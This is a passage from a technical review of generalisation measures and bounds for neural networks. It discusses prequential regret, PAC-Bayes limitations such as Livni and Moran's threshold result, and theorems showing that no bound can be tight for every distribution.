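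Each measure was wrong in every comparison for at least one change of setting. Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe standard, so Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at each type of change separately. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. All the measures had difficulty with depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures did well in part of the range. One of these was reliable when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10. Width hardly affected the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 changes in width had an effect larger than the noise.

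Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can track the generalisation gap without causing it. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten leaves its predictions unchanged, but any bound proportional to the size of the weights becomes ten times as large. Such a bound may track the gap for networks trained with one procedure, where the size of the weights reflects how hard the data were to separate, but fail when the procedure changes.

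*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) reports failures of this kind in a 50-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate lowered the path norm on small training sets from about 100,000 to about 0.1 but barely changed the test error. The PAC-Bayes measure from the 2019 study was steadier, but it had nearly the same value on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which had very different test errors.

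The marginal-likelihood bound, which uses −log P(F), put the three data sets in the right order and fell with more data at about the right rates. Zhang and Louis computed it on two-class versions of the data in the limit of infinitely wide networks, so it can't reflect the choice of optimiser. Optimisers do affect generalisation, and Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond when changing the optimiser alters the predictions. They object only to measures that change a lot when predictions and test error stay almost the same.

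They also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. As the training set grew, the complexity term stayed almost flat, while the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error. They concluded that the bounds are tight mainly because compression leaves a large training error. The flat complexity term is weaker evidence, because the description length can hardly change when a network has a fixed number of trained values, each rounded to a few levels.

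### Prequential regret and the weights

Yang and colleagues applied the correlation test to prequential regret, the length of a prequential code for the labels minus their code length under the final network. They also proved a link between regret and the description length of the weights. Blier and Ollivier had earlier argued informally that the code must somehow contain the weights, because the receiver can retrain the network from the labels it receives.

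To make this precise, fix the training inputs X and let the labels Y vary as the source of the data would produce them. Training on each possible list of labels gives a joint distribution T over labels and weights θ. The theorem is

E[regret] ≥ I(Y; θ | X) + E[KL(P‖Q)]

where P is the true distribution of the labels given the inputs, and Q is the distribution that the prequential code assigns to them. The mutual information I(Y; θ | X) is the average number of bits that the weights reveal about the labels. If training involves no randomness, this equals the average length of the best code for the weights, for a receiver who knows X and T. If training is random, it is the net cost after the bits-back discount.

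The theorem requires that the final network give the training labels a probability p_θ(Y) of at least T(Y | X, θ). That second probability is the one an observer would assign to the labels after seeing the inputs and the weights. The proof is short:

1. By the condition, the regret is at least log [T(Y | X, θ)/Q(Y)].
2. Bayes's rule gives T(Y | X, θ) = P(Y) T(θ | X, Y)/T(θ | X).
3. Substituting splits the logarithm into log [T(θ | X, Y)/T(θ | X)] and log [P(Y)/Q(Y)], whose averages are the two terms of the theorem.

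Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly, but they expect it to hold when many lists of labels lead to the same weights, and to fail when a network underfits or memorises heavily. If training always ends with no training errors, the observer can run the network on the inputs and read off the labels, so T(Y | X, θ) is 1. The condition then requires a training loss of exactly zero, which an ordinary classifier with finite weights never reaches. The same requirement applies if the labels contain no noise.

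The failure matters little when the training loss is small. T(Y | X, θ) can't exceed 1, so the full prequential code length always satisfies the inequality, and regret differs from it only by the training loss. However, label smoothing trained the CIFAR-100 networks to give the correct class a probability of about 0.9. At exactly 0.9, the training loss would be 0.15 bits per label, or 7,500 bits over 50,000 labels.

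The theorem's description length also differs from an ordinary one because its code uses the true distribution of labels. If the labels are noiseless and training is deterministic, someone who knows the inputs and the true function can work out the weights without a message. The weights then have a description length of zero, however much the network learned.

### Correlations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

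For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 images. They combined three depths, three levels of weight decay and three batch sizes, and trained each of these 27 combinations with four seeds on each of five subsets. They coded the labels in up to 40 blocks of increasing size, and each stage of training continued from the weights of the previous one. The procedure takes about six times as much computation as training the final network alone.

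| Measure | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Kendall, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Best combination of weight and representation information | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The other two rows are information-theoretic estimates from an earlier study that used the same grid of settings. All figures exclude networks with training accuracy of 85% or less.

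On CIFAR-100, the team trained 99 networks, three for each of 33 settings, and again found Pearson correlations of at least 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. These networks were severely underfitted, with training accuracies below 25%, because they were small and trained with very strong weight decay. Their generalisation gaps were also small, so including them would strengthen the correlation even though the theorem doesn't cover them.

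A strong correlation is less surprising than it first appears. The prequential code length adds up losses on labels that the network hasn't yet trained on. Divided by the number of labels, the regret is therefore

average loss on each new block − final training loss

while the gap in loss is test loss minus final training loss. Both subtract the same quantity, and both start from losses on unseen examples. With blocks that grow at a constant rate, networks that have already trained on more than 6,500 images encode half of the labels. Jiang and colleagues ruled out measures with access to a validation set. Regret needs no separate validation set, but every block after the first serves as one before it joins the training data.

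The regret is still useful because it estimates generalisation without permanently setting any examples aside. But the correlation doesn't show that the complexity of the weights determines the generalisation gap. To test that, one could compare regret with an ordinary held-out estimate and repeat the analysis within groups whose members differ in only one setting. Yang and colleagues report only correlations pooled across settings.

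### Is the regret guarantee informative?

The theorem limits only the average description length, so Yang and colleagues use Markov's inequality to limit the length for one training set. This multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, or 40 at 95% confidence. The PAC-MDL bound then treats the network as a message of

log₂ C(m + n, m) + (2/δ) E[regret] bits

for m training and n test examples. The first term is the cost of naming the split. With 15,000 training images and 10,000 test images, it comes to about 24,270 bits. That is enough, as calculated earlier, for the bound to allow errors on all 10,000 test images even if the regret is zero.

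A second version of the guarantee, for randomised training, limits the error over the training and test images together. Even with no training errors and no regret, this limit is at least 67%, while a network that got every training image right and every test image wrong would have a combined error of only 40%. For the CIFAR-100 experiments, the limit is at least 42% and the combined error of such a network would be 17%.

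If someone found a way to avoid the penalty for the split, the first version would rule out 90% test error (random guessing) for a CIFAR-10 network with no training errors only if the expected regret were below about 470 bits. Sending the first block of 100 labels with a uniform code takes 332 bits. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the best network's code for the first 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels was about as long as a uniform code, or 16,600 bits. Forty times that is 664,000 bits, while listing all 15,000 labels outright takes 49,800.

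The expected regret is also an average over possible training sets, so a single training run can't determine it. The guarantee therefore adds no numerical evidence beyond the correlations.

### A simple class with no PAC-Bayes guarantee

Some limits of PAC-Bayes bounds apply whatever the prior. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) studies thresholds on the whole numbers, which label every number up to some k as −1 and every larger number as +1. Any learner that returns a threshold consistent with its examples needs fewer than 50 of them to get an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

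Livni and Moran prove that PAC-Bayes can't explain this. For any learner that uses m examples, and any number N, there is a distribution of noiseless examples on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds N or the error exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with knowledge of the distribution.

The proof first uses Ramsey theory to find a large set of numbers on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples. It then draws the inputs uniformly from this set, with the true threshold in the middle. A successful learner must switch from predicting −1 to predicting +1 somewhere, so its probability of predicting +1 jumps at some training point. Moving that point between its neighbours moves the jump but leaves the order unchanged. If the set is large enough, no single prior can be close to the posteriors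 for all the possible positions.

The distribution has to be tailored to the learner. If the input distribution is known beforehand, a learner can use only about 1/ε thresholds that approximate all the others, and a uniform prior over these gives a good bound.

The numbers involved are also enormous. The size of the set that Ramsey theory guarantees among the first n numbers is found by starting with n, taking the logarithm m times and dividing by a large constant. With m = 50 examples, the constant is about 10⁴⁹⁵, so n would have to exceed a tower of about 50 exponentials. For inputs stored as 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a divergence of at most 44.4 nats, and the binary KL bound on the error falls below 25% after about 176 noiseless examples. PAC-Bayes therefore gives a guarantee here, though only with several times more data than necessary.

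According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper had not used the tightest PAC-Bayes bound. Livni and Moran replied that even Seeger's binary KL bound can fail. A tighter formula doesn't help when the divergence is unbounded.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result by showing that a class can have a learner with a controlled divergence only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts one example at a time. It is infinite for thresholds on the whole numbers. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) gives a similar negative result for gradient descent on convex problems, where the analyst adds Gaussian noise to the final weights to obtain a posterior.

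### Bounds that cannot be tight for every distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether any bound could be close to the true error for every learner and every distribution. They study overparameterised settings, which they define as those where no learner can succeed on all the distributions considered.

The earlier example with 128 inputs shows that a bound that uses only the returned function and the training set can't be accurate for every learner. Suppose a learner sees the labels of 64 inputs and returns a function h that fits them. If the learner always returns h when it fits, and h happens to be the target, the error is zero. If the learner instead picked h at random from all the functions that fit, h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, or about 25% of all 128. The bound has the same value in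 both cases, so it is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove this for any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. The failure affects about half the combinations of learner and distribution they consider, not just a few unusual cases. They suggest this partly explains why Jiang and colleagues found no measure that worked everywhere.

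A bound can also use a full description of the learner. This helps when the learner ignores its data, because its training error is then already a good estimate of its error on new data. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a learner does well on part of a rich class, no bound for it can be tight over the whole class.

One of their examples has 11 labels. Each target multiplies the entries of the input by fixed coefficients and adds the results modulo 11, so any two targets disagree on 10/11 of the inputs. The learner sees n examples and prefers functions from a particular family with n free coefficients. If the target belongs to the family, the learner usually finds it. If not, some other function in the family usually fits the n labels, and the learner returns that one and gets 91% of inputs wrong. One can rarely tell from the training set which case applies. Any estimate of the learner's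 error is therefore off by at least 45 percentage points with probability above 40%, averaged over targets, compared with 50% for a coin toss between 0% and 91%.

These theorems don't apply to a held-out test set, because it supplies examples that the learner didn't use. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may reject their definition of overparameterised, or may not need a bound to be tight everywhere, since one can compute it for a particular network and see whether it is tight there. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the distributions or learners for which it should be tight.

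A PAC-Bayes prior already expresses such an assumption, since the bound is tight only when the prior suits the target.

### Why the specification measure has no such test

Correlation studies need a measure that doesn't use the test error, but the specification measure counts the fitting hypotheses whose test error is below ε. Neither of the two ways to choose ε gives a meaningful correlation.

The measure describes a task and a hypothesis space. If ε is the same for every network, all 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks would get the same number of bits for the same training set, so there would be no ranking to compare with their generalisation gaps.

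Boopathy and colleagues instead set ε to each network's own test error when they estimate how many bits of inductive bias an architecture provides, so a lower test error gives a higher estimate. For networks with no training errors, the generalisation gap equals the test error. Ranking these networks by bits therefore exactly reverses their ranking by gap, and Kendall's τ would be −1 whenever the estimate strictly rises as ε falls, even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a million.

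On small problems, one can also compare the estimated fraction of good hypotheses with a direct count from guess-and-check. Another test is to fix ε and the hypothesis space, compute the measure for several tasks, and see whether it predicts how much data new learners need on each. That prediction could fail, because a task with a high specification measure may still be easy for a learner whose bias happens to suit it.
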